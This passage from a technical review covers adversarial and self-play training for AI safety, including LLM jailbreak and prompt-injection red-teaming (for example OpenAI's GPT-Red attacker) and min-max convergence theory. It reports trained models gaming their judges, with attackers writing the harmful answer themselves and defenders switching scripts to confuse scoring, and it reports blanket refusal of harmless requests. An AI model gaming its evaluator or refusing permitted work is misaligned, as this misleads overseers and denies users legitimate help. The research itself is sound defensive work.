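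| AlpacaEval | 29.9% | 28.6% | 27.6% | 29.9% | 13.1% | 32.8% |
| Arena-Hard, answer quality | 55.5% | 52.2% | 61.3% | 33.6% | 13.6% | 41.0% |

AdvGame was much stronger against most of the readable attacks but no better overall against GCG, which doesn't produce natural-language attacks like those AdvGame trains on. On Llama, AdvGame also did worse than Self-RedTeam on DAN and refused about 30% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak.

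The comparison isn't entirely fair to Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues used its published weights for Qwen but trained the Llama version themselves. Liu and colleagues report a much better Llama model, which answered 93.6% of the harmless requests and lost 13% of its AlpacaEval score, compared with 56% for the version Paulus and colleagues trained. AdvGame could also use up to 768 GPU-hours per run, compared with 8 to 16 for Self-RedTeam, and its judges were several times larger.

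The payoff may also contribute little to the improvement. Paulus and colleagues removed other parts of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns the format but not how to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Current weights, not averaged weights, write the training outputs | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

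Averaging the weights and comparing answers in pairs matter more than training the attacker. None of these versions restores the zero-sum payoff, so they don't test the gibberish argument, though it is plausible.

A third method does well with a game that is mostly zero-sum. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) reward the defender for resisting whatever the attacker earns points for, and separately for helping with harmless requests. The two models take turns training, with ten updates each. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, their Qwen2.5-7B defender failed on 4.7% of HarmBench, 21.2% of WildJailbreak and 24.0% of DAN. Paulus and colleagues used different judges, so small differences between the two papers' results mean little.

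### OpenAI's automated attacker

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses self-play at a much larger scale. OpenAI trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, starting from the weights of GPT-5.5 and using about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. The attacker was trained mainly on prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material such as a web page or email so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's.

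In each round, GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks give invalid attacks a reward of zero. The defender earns its reward by ignoring the injected instructions and finishing the original task, so it gets no reward for refusing to work.

In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust to held-out prompt injections than those trained against fixed attackers, even when the fixed attackers could test their drafts. For the production model GPT-5.6, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks during ordinary reinforcement learning, so GPT-5.6 was not a player in the self-play game.

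OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the held-out set. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% succeeded. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 had also resisted all the human-written attacks from that competition.

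The human attacks are useful evidence because GPT-Red did not write them. But they were written for older models, so they don't show how GPT-5.6 would do against people who could adapt to it. Some of the improvement over earlier models may also come from other changes in training.

### A narrow or weak attacker

An attacker can earn high rewards by repeating one tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, even though the seeds varied widely. Its success rate stayed high and so didn't reveal the problem, but its prompts grew more alike and only about 60% kept the seed's intent. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

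A defender that learns doesn't always prevent this. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, which may explain why their defender was weaker on DAN. They tried to fix this by encouraging the attacker to choose words more randomly. One method kept the word choices varied but left the dominant strategy unchanged. They suggest rewarding attacks that use a different strategy from earlier attempts, but did not test this. The adversary of Chen, Wang and colleagues applies the same idea to activations.

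Training an attacker against several defenders can also keep it from relying on one kind of attack. In OpenAI's early experiments, attackers that faced a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others, so it had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses.

A weak attacker causes a different problem. If the defender blocks every attack, all its answers earn about the same reward, so it learns little. An attack success rate near zero from the start is therefore a bad sign. Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker alone. Skipping this stage raised the average failure rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, but the results varied so much across three runs that the size of the effect is uncertain.

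### Blanket refusal

A defender can look safe because it refuses too much, so a designer who counts only harmful answers can choose the worse model. *MAGIC* compared its full game with training on plain harmful and harmless requests without an attacker. The model trained without an attacker gave fewer harmful answers on WildJailbreak, 12.7% compared with 19.8%. But it answered only 49.6% of the harmless requests that sounded suspicious, while the full-game model answered 96.8%.

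Liu and colleagues found an even larger effect when they tested Sheshadri and colleagues' activation attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The model went from answering 92.4% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests to answering 0.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues' own result was very different.

The main remedy is to have the attacker disguise both harmful and harmless requests, and to reward the defender for answering the harmless ones. Written reasoning can also help. Self-RedTeam's Llama model answered 93.6% of the suspicious-sounding harmless requests with written reasoning, but only 52.8% without it.

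### Gaming the judge

Both players learn what the judge rewards, including its mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an attacker in a long conversation may answer the harmful request itself instead of getting the defender to do so, so they give no reward for prompts with formatting that suggests an answer, such as code blocks and numbered lists. They also penalise a defender that responds to an English request by switching to a language with a different script, since this can confuse the judge.

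A rising training reward doesn't prove that a model is improving. When Paulus and colleagues had their judge score answers separately, rewards rose higher than with pairwise comparisons, but the model did worse on the safety tests. The two runs' rewards came from different judges, so the runs could be compared only on the outside tests.

In *MAGIC*, the model also seems to have gamed its training judge to some extent. According to that judge, harmful answers to HarmBench's plain requests fell from 25.0% to 1.9%. With GPT-4o as the judge, they fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. The two judges gave nearly the same rate for the original model, so GPT-4o wasn't simply stricter overall. Training made the model safer, but probably by less than the training judge indicated.

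Liu and colleagues checked for the same problem by changing judges. A model trained with one judge still improved when scored by another, and separate judges confirmed the improvements against PAIR and X-Teaming. The final test should always use a judge that was not involved in training.

### Forgetting old attacks

A defender that trains only against the latest attacker may lose its resistance to earlier ones, and this loss doesn't show up in its results against the current attacker. The attacker can then reuse an old attack, much as the players in the three-model table cycle through the same choices.

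A designer can check for forgetting by saving both players at regular intervals and testing every saved attacker against every saved defender. If the newest defender blocks the newest attacker but fails against the first one, it has forgotten something. *MAGIC* ran such a test with 320 HarmBench requests. In OpenAI's version, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender, which suggests that the attacker had not forgotten its skills. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others.

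The usual remedy is to keep a pool of past opponents and draw from it during training, which resembles fictitious play. GPT-Red's final training run used a suite of past OpenAI models as defenders. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, describes ROMANCE, which trains cooperating agents against a changing population of varied attackers. It also describes systems that keep and refine the attacks that still work against the current defence.

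Storing successful attacks takes less memory than storing whole attackers. *UniGame* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2025) stores attacks on a model that both interprets and generates images. A small added network perturbs the model's internal representation of an image, and the model turns the result into a new picture. If the new picture keeps the original's meaning but causes a large enough error, it goes into a buffer for later training. However, stored attacks can't adapt to the new defender, whereas a saved attacker can at least write new prompts for it.

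OpenAI's experiments support using several defenders to keep the attacker varied, but they don't measure how much a pool of past attackers reduces forgetting in the defender. A designer can measure this by training one defender against only the latest attacker and another, with the same amount of computation, against a mix of old and new attackers, then running both against every saved attacker.

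## When the game converges and when it cannot be expected to

A saved attacker that beats the newest defender is a sign that training is going in circles. This also happens in much simpler games. Suppose the learner chooses a number x, the adversary chooses a number y, and the learner's loss is xy. At x = 0 and y = 0, neither player gains by changing only its own number, because the loss stays at zero.

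In simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, both players step at the same moment, the learner down its slope and the adversary up its own. With a step size of 0.1, the rule is

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

From (1, 0), the first three steps lead to (1, 0.1), (0.99, 0.2) and (0.97, 0.299). Every step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1.01, so the distance grows by about 0.5%. The players circle the solution once every 63 steps, and each circuit leaves them 37% farther away. With a step size of 0.01, they still spiral outward, but each circuit takes ten times as many steps and adds only 3% to the distance.

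If the players take turns, with the adversary responding to the new x, they circle the solution forever at a nearly constant distance, but their average position approaches it. After 1,000 steps from (1, 0), the averages of x and y are both within about 0.02 of zero.

"The game converges" can mean three things. Average play may approach a solution, as it does here when the players take turns. The final model may approach a solution, which doesn't happen here. Or the players may reach a first-order stationary point, where neither can improve by a small step along its own gradient. The point (0, 0) is stationary, but neither version of the procedure reaches it.

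Regret bounds are about average play, while the recent hardness results are about stationary points.

### A classifier that keeps flipping

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) reports endless switching in the adversarial training of a linear classifier. Each feature has a mean of μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1, and the adversary may shift the feature's value by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if ε ≥ μ, because the adversary can then make the two class means meet or cross.

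Suppose the only feature has a mean of 0.1 and no noise, and the adversary has a budget of 0.3. The loss is the hinge loss plus w²/2, where w is the learner's weight. The hinge loss is 1 minus the correct class's score, or zero if that is negative. The learner's best weight then equals the shifted mean of class +1.

| Round | Current weight | Adversary's shift for class +1 | Shifted mean | Learner's new weight |
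|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The weight changes sign every round. Yet the game has an equilibrium, in which the adversary shifts the mean by only −0.1, to zero. The feature then carries no information, so the learner gives it zero weight, and shifting it no longer affects the loss. Balcan and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium always exists in their game, that all equilibria have the same classifier, and that this classifier ignores every non-robust feature.

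Another experiment used a classifier with one robust feature, which was right 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak non-robust features. Alternating training produced a model with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. The equilibrium classifier would use only the robust feature and have 70% accuracy with or without an attack.

The damage depends on how far the learner moves in each round. In distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, a learner that took one gradient step per round reached about the same robust accuracy as a method that avoids the flipping. Adding a second step lowered robust accuracy by 10%, and adding a third lowered it by almost 20%. Standard PGD training also takes one learner step per attack, which may be partly why it doesn't usually flip like this.

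### Two ways to stop the flipping

The adversary in the table responds only to the latest weight. Its average payoff over the cycle is 0.95. If it had shifted the mean by −0.3 in every round, its average payoff against the same sequence of weights would have been 1.07. Its regret is therefore 0.12 per round, however long the game lasts. Averaging doesn't give the learner an equilibrium strategy either, since an even mixture of the two weights has a worst-case expected loss of 1.07, compared with 1 at the equilibrium.

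A no-regret adversary can't keep making this mistake, because its average regret must go to zero. In this example, the loss is linear in the shift, so gradient steps are a no-regret rule. Suppose the adversary starts with no shift and moves by half the slope each round, while the learner still plays its full best response. The weights are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and the shift approaches −0.1.

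Even the final weight converges here, but that isn't guaranteed in general. Balcan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras showing that the players' actual choices can cycle when both use a standard family of no-regret rules.

The other remedy is to solve the adversary's problem exactly and put the answer into the learner's loss. For a linear classifier, the worst shift always goes against the sign of the weight, so the worst-case loss in the example is

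1 − 0.1w + 0.3|w| + w²/2

Near zero, raising w increases the loss by 0.2 per unit and lowering it increases the loss by 0.4 per unit, so the best weight is zero. The learner no longer exploits a perturbation that the adversary is about to change, because the formula includes the adversary's response to each new weight. Balcan and colleagues proved that this method gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. On the digit task, with five gradient steps per round, it reached about 80% robust accuracy by the tenth round, compared with 20% for alternating training.

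Deep networks have no such formula. PGD training approximates one by searching for a new perturbation after every small change to the weights.

### What makes a stationary point hard to find

When the loss is non-convex for the learner and non-concave for the adversary, theorists usually look for an approximate stationary point. A pair (x, y) is stationary to precision ε if, for every permitted x′ and y′,

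∇ₓf · (x′ − x) ≥ −ε and ∇ᵧf · (y′ − y) ≤ ε

A point is stationary to precision ε if neither player could gain more than ε by moving anywhere in its set, assuming the slopes at that point stayed the same. In the xy game with both numbers between −1 and 1, the point (0.01, 0) is stationary to precision 0.01. At (1, 0), the adversary could gain 1.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) showed that an approximate stationary point always exists if the loss is smooth and the set of permitted choices is convex, closed and bounded, but finding one is difficult. With only a learner, gradient descent works because every sufficiently small step lowers the loss, so it can't return to an earlier point. The number of steps needed to find an ε-approximate stationary point then grows as 1/ε². With two players, one lowers the loss and the other raises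 it, so no single quantity has to improve at every step.

Two classes of search problem describe this difference. PPAD contains problems that amount to finding another end of a path, given one end, in a graph that may have exponentially many nodes. CLS contains the problems in PPAD that can also be solved by a search in which some score improves at every step, though possibly for exponentially many steps. A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in the class. Researchers don't expect fast algorithms for problems that are hard for either class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game that isn't zero-sum is PPAD-hard.

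### The hardness results, 2020 to 2026

Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-complete if the constraints are coupled, meaning that one player's choice can limit the other's, for example by requiring x and y to stay close together. Adversarial training usually has separate constraints, since the permitted change to a pixel doesn't depend on the network's weights.

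The proof required the constraints on x and y to be coupled. In *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) gave a simpler proof that works even if the loss is quadratic in x and linear in y. Known algorithms solve such games efficiently when the constraints are separate.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled the case of separate constraints in February 2026. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* proves that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard even when each variable can be anything from 0 to 1. The proof uses a loss function that combines two PPAD-hard problems. The first is a logic circuit with loops. A node in the circuit has the value 1 if the two players' variables for it are far apart and 0 if they are close. Every node also contains a copy of the second problem, and the circuit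 can malfunction only if the variables at some node solve that copy. Any stationary point therefore gives a solution to one of the two problems.

That result assumes that PPAD problems have no fast algorithm. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves a bound without this assumption. The bound applies to any algorithm that learns about the loss only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points, even with unlimited computing time between queries. It still holds if the algorithm can also query derivatives up to any fixed order.

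The losses shown to be hard in these two papers are complicated, which left open whether simpler ones were easy. In June 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms (*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*). *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) independently proved that the quadratic case is PPAD-complete. Linear losses are easy, so two is the lowest degree at which the problem is hard.

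All of these constructions use many variables. In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) showed in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding a stationary point is CLS-hard, a weaker kind of hardness, even with one variable per player. A deterministic algorithm then needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries to reach precision ε. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 queries for six decimal places and a million for twelve.

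| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled constraints, 2020 | Time polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε, unless PPAD = P; polynomially many queries, with no assumption | Separate constraints |
| Separate constraints, February 2026 | Time polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε, unless PPAD = P | Methods that use few queries but a lot of computation |
| Query bound, May 2026 | Polynomially many queries when 1/ε grows polynomially with the dimension | Efficient methods for a fixed ε |
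| Quadratic losses, June 2026 | The same as in February, even for these simple losses | Efficient methods for a fixed ε |
| One variable per player, October 2026 | Time polynomial in the number of digits of precision, unless every CLS problem has a fast algorithm | Time polynomial in 1/ε |

The last gap is real, because a grid search works when there are only two variables. For a smooth loss, a grid with spacing proportional to ε has about 1/ε² points, and one of them is approximately stationary.

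### What structure makes possible

Changing the loss in the first example to xy − y² makes simultaneous descent-ascent converge. The adversary then has a single best choice, y = x/2, and its payoff falls on either side. Starting from (1, 0) with the same step size of 0.1, the method is within 0.0005 of the solution after 100 steps, compared with 1.64 in the original game.

More generally, if the adversary's payoff is concave and neither player's constraints depend on the other's choice, known methods find an approximate stationary point in time polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε, even when the learner's loss is non-convex. The payoff of an adversary that reweights a list of losses is concave because it is linear in the weights. The hardness results therefore don't apply to group DRO or to the digit experiment of Chen and colleagues. The model found this way may still be far from the best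 one.

A weaker condition is also enough. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires the adversary's slope to be steep whenever its payoff is far below the maximum:

½‖∇ᵧf‖² ≥ μ × (highest payoff − current payoff)

Under this condition, there may be many peaks, but they must all be equally high, and a gradient search can't stall below them. This would help explain why Mądry and colleagues' repeated searches all reached similar losses, but nobody has proved that the condition holds for attacks on deep networks.

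Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, worked out how many steps descent-ascent takes under the PL condition to reach a model at which the worst-case loss has a slope of at most ε. With exact gradients, the number of steps grows as κ²/ε² for the plain method and about κ/ε² for Smoothed-AGDA, a modified form of alternating descent-ascent. Here κ is the limit on how quickly the gradients can change, divided by μ. If κ is 10 and ε is 0.01, that is a million steps compared with 100,000, ignoring constants. Noisy gradients add a term that grows as κ⁴/ε⁴ for the plain method and κ²/ε⁴ for Smoothed-AGDA.

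The adversary also has to move much faster than the learner. Ha proved that the adversary's steps should be larger by a factor of order κ², or about 100 times as large when κ is 10, and that the plain method can fail to find a stationary point if the ratio is much smaller. Taking several adversary steps for each learner step also works under the PL condition. PGD training also does this, but without the guarantee.

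### Proofs for neural networks

A few results cover networks directly, though only shallow ones. According to Mianjy and Arora, earlier proofs for adversarial training required very wide networks with a particular random initialisation, and one required a width exponential in the number of inputs. These proofs showed that the training loss becomes small under the attack used in training, but not that this attack finds the worst perturbation.

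Mianjy and Arora proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer of any width. Their adversary maximises the reflected loss, which lets them prove that its search succeeds, and their guarantee covers new data as well as training data. But the guarantee counts only attacks that make the network wrong by some minimum margin. It also requires that a linear classifier be able to separate the two classes with a gap, γ, larger than the attack budget, ν. The number of training steps grows roughly as 1/(γ − ν)², so a budget of half the gap takes four times as many steps as a tiny budget, and a budget of 90% of the gap takes a hundred times as many.

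In other games, both players are neural networks. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) study games with hidden convexity, where the loss is convex in the learner's outputs and concave in the adversary's, but neither convex nor concave in the weights. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that alternating descent-ascent from a suitable random start reaches an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Alternating the updates is important because simultaneous steps can diverge in such games.

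The width needed grows in proportion to the cube of the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs. With 1,000 examples and 100 inputs, that is about 10 million hidden units, ignoring other factors. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also prove a theorem for games in which both players choose inputs to fixed random networks. In ordinary adversarial training, one player chooses weights and the other chooses pixels, so neither theorem applies directly.

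### Asking for a different kind of solution

Another way to avoid the hardness is to stop looking for a single stationary pair. Kalavasis and colleagues mention recent solution concepts that are easier to compute and resemble correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends a choice to each player and neither gains by ignoring its recommendation. Chen and colleagues' method also avoids the problem, by returning a mixture and assuming a training oracle.

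In *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep a single model but replace the adversary's set with a finite sample of points. At each point, they use the slope of the loss to estimate how much higher it could go nearby. If every permitted choice is within a distance β of some sampled point, the error in the worst-case loss is of order β², whereas taking the highest sampled loss gives an error of order β. Ignoring constants, a β of 0.1 gives an error of about 0.01 instead of about 0.1.

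This could suit an adversary that controls a few simulator settings. Halving β requires about 32 times as many points when the adversary controls five settings, but about 2³⁰⁷² times as many when it controls the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

### Why worst-case hardness says little about one network

A hardness proof shows that no fast method works on every loss in some class, but it doesn't show how common the hard losses are. Finding the lowest point of a general non-convex loss is also intractable, yet ordinary training routinely produces useful networks. The hard losses in these proofs encode logic circuits, and nobody has shown that image classification or driving produces similar losses. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis suggest that gradient methods often converge because practical games have hidden structure.

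The proofs also use extreme numbers. The February construction requires a precision below 2⁻¹⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁴². The May construction turns a circuit with m nodes into a game with about m¹² variables per player, but proves only that the number of queries needed grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of m^(1/3). In terms of the number of variables, d, that exponent grows as d^(1/36), which is about 2.2 for a trillion variables, so the proof sets no meaningful minimum for a network of that size. The true minimum could be much higher, and sharper proofs may follow.

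The results show that no fast training procedure is certain to reach a precise stationary point for every smooth loss, unless the loss has extra structure. The designer of a particular model therefore has to check whether the training run worked.

### A stationary point can be a bad model

Reaching a stationary point would not show that the game had been solved. Daskalakis and colleagues give an example with no pair of choices in which each is the best response to the other. The loss is (x − y)², with x and y between 0 and 1. The learner chooses x to match y, and the adversary chooses y to be far from x. The learner minimizes its worst-case loss by choosing x = 0.5, which limits the loss to 0.25.

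Every pair with x = y is stationary, because both slopes are zero there. But the adversary's payoff there is the lowest possible. Gradient descent-ascent can end at one of the worst of these pairs, as it does from (0.4, 0.5) with a step size of 0.1.

| Step | x | y | Loss during training | Worst-case loss of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
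| 25 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The adversary moves up to get away from the learner, and the learner follows it to the edge. The run then converges in the usual sense, since both players stop moving and the training loss goes to zero. But the final x has the highest worst-case loss of any choice, because the adversary could jump to y = 0. The adversary doesn't find that move because it only takes small steps from its current position.

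Luo and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that the worst response to x is what matters, while a stationary point only describes small moves around the current pair. Even if the adversary always finds the worst response, a learner step may not help, as the counterexample to the usual reading of Danskin's theorem showed.

### Checking a training run

The most useful check is to freeze the model and solve the adversary's problem again from fresh starting points. In the example, a search from any y below 1 goes straight to 0 and finds the loss of 1. For an image classifier, the new searches should start from new random perturbations and take more steps than in training. For a simulator, they should use new settings or a newly trained adversary. If the new searches find a much higher loss than the training adversary did, the training loss is misleadingly low.

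The highest loss found is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so this check can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. If one start in ten leads to a higher peak, twenty independent starts will all miss it about 12% of the time, and fifty will all miss it about 0.5% of the time.

The designer can also track the best-response gap, which Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis call the Nash gap. This is the highest loss the adversary could cause with the model fixed, minus the lowest loss the learner could reach with the adversary's choice fixed. For xy with both numbers between −1 and 1, the gap is |x| + |y|, which is zero only at the solution. For (x − y)², the learner can always reach zero loss by matching y, so the gap equals the last column of the table. It rises to 1 as the players settle at the bad stationary point.

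For a network, both parts of the gap have to be estimated by search. A new attack estimates the first, and training a copy of the model against the frozen adversary estimates the second. An imperfect attack finds too low a maximum and imperfect training finds too high a minimum, so the measured gap is never larger than the true one. A large measured gap therefore proves that the players are not at an equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that the searches were weak.

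The gap can also stay positive at the best possible model. In the (x − y)² game, it is never below 0.25, so training that waits for it to reach zero would never stop. It helps to record the learner's and adversary's parts of the gap separately. If the learner's part is large, the model could do much better against the current adversary, but that improvement may not make it more robust. Balcan and colleagues' learner made this kind of improvement every time it flipped its weight. The adversary's part directly measures how vulnerable the current model is.

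Finally, the designer should keep earlier checkpoints and score them all with the same fresh attack. In the (x − y)² run, the model at step 5 has a quarter of the final model's worst-case loss, but a designer who looked only at the training loss would choose step 50.

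## Does the robustness hold against stronger and unseen attacks?

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that no permitted change can turn into errors. When testers run a new attack on a frozen model, they can only measure the share of inputs on which the attack fails, and a weak search can miss changes that would cause errors. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this measured share is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

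A tester can make the attack harder to withstand without changing the data by searching the same set of changes more thoroughly, allowing other kinds of change, or training a new opponent.

### When gradients mislead the attack

A model can defeat a gradient search without being robust. Suppose its first layer turns every pixel value above 0.5 into 1 and every other value into 0. At a pixel value of 0.45, the slope of the layer's output is zero, so PGD has no direction in which to move the pixel, even though raising it by 0.06 would flip the output. An attack that tries changes and checks the model's output can find the flip. Researchers call this problem gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

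Training can produce such a layer without anyone intending it. Training against a gradient attack rewards anything that makes the attack fail, and masking gradients works as well for this as real robustness. Maini and colleagues searched over training settings for digit classifiers, and nearly all their networks scored above 50% against gradient attacks alone. When they added one gradient-free attack, only 10% of the runs that trained on the worst of three separate attacks stayed above 40%. The vulnerable networks tended to have first-layer filters that acted as thresholds, much like the layer in the example.

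Combining different attacks makes masking easier to detect. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one maximising cross-entropy and the other a ratio of differences between class scores. The third looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. If one attack fools 40 images out of 100 and another fools 35, including 10 that the first one missed, robust accuracy against both is 50%, compared with 60% and 65% against each alone.

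An AutoAttack score doesn't show how much lower a better search could push it. To estimate this, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built their own combinations of gradient attacks, using up to 12,000 passes through the network per image. They tested them on 13 models that they hadn't used to design the combinations. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was still stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average. For ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall length of the change, the new combinations lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and from 20.3% to 15.5% on one ImageNet model. Standard ℓ∞ scores therefore seem hard to lower further with general-purpose gradient attacks. But the new combinations include no gradient-free attack, so these results can't rule out masking.

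A fixed set of attacks may also miss a weakness specific to one defence. An adaptive attack is designed around the defence it targets. Against the threshold layer, for example, an attacker could replace the threshold with a smooth curve when computing gradients, then try the resulting image on the real network. Many published defences proved much weaker than their first tests suggested once researchers tried adaptive attacks on them.

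*Auto-ART* (2026) screens for masking before the main evaluation. One of its checks compares white-box attacks, which can use the model's gradients, with black-box attacks, which can't. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack finds many more errors, the white-box search has failed and its score is weak evidence of robustness.

### The best scores in 2026

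*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. The table gives the results for two datasets with ℓ∞ attacks.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attack budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Best robust accuracy | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Mean robust accuracy | 53.4% | 46.7% |
| Mean accuracy on unaltered images | 87.5% | 73.1% |
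| Mean loss of ordinary accuracy | 7.6 points | 8.5 points |

The last row compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related architecture. The CIFAR-10 record holder is 93.6% accurate on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so these records are not recent.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels, so not all of the remaining 25% are real mistakes. Their scaling laws, which predict robust accuracy from model size, data and computation, show it levelling off near 90%. That leaves about 15 points to gain, and they considered it impractical to gain most of them by scaling alone.

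### Larger budgets and other norms

Accuracy at one perturbation budget is a weak guide to accuracy at others. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained with PGD had 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255.

Scionis and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve of robust accuracy against attack budget. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change to each image that causes an error. If the smallest changes for four images are 3, 6, 10 and 20 levels, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 8 and 25% at a budget of 16. The curves of two models can cross, so the choice of budget can decide which one ranks higher. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking.

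The norm matters even more. An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of all the changes to an image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12 lets the attack turn twelve values from black to white, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 is allowed under the ℓ∞ budget but adds up to about 96, far over the ℓ1 budget. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so training against one attack leaves out some of the changes the other can make.

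The table shows how five CIFAR-10 networks performed under AutoAttack in tests by Scionis and colleagues. The first two share an architecture and come from the same earlier paper.

| Trained against | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| ℓ2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| All three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| ℓ∞, a stronger model | 67.8% | 70.9% | 10.3% |

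The ℓ∞ networks remain fairly accurate under ℓ2 attack because this ℓ2 budget is small. Spread evenly, it changes each value by only 0.009, well within the ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. An ℓ1 attack can concentrate its changes on a few pixels, and the stronger ℓ∞ model then classifies only 10.3% of images correctly. The ℓ2 network has the highest worst-case accuracy of the five, 43.1%, but under ℓ∞ attack it scores 13.5 points lower than the ℓ∞ network with the same architecture.

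### Training on several kinds of change

The obvious remedy is to train on every norm the model might face. On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues found that a model trained on ℓ∞ alone withstood attacks in all three norms on only 15.6% of images. Their combined method raised this to 47.0% and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy only from 50.7% to 48.0%. The loss in ℓ∞ accuracy was much larger on handwritten digits, where the method lowered it from 90.3% to 62.7% while raising accuracy against all three norms from 3.7% to 58.4%.

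The 47.0% may also be too high. The network from Maini and colleagues in the table above scored 35.5% under ℓ∞ attack alone, so it can't score more than that against all three norms together. That test used an ℓ∞ budget about 5% larger and may not have used their best network, but a stronger attack probably explains part of the difference.

Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, treat each attack as a separate training domain, like photographs from different hospitals. They apply a method called REx, which adds a penalty for uneven losses:

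average loss over the attacks + β × variance of the losses

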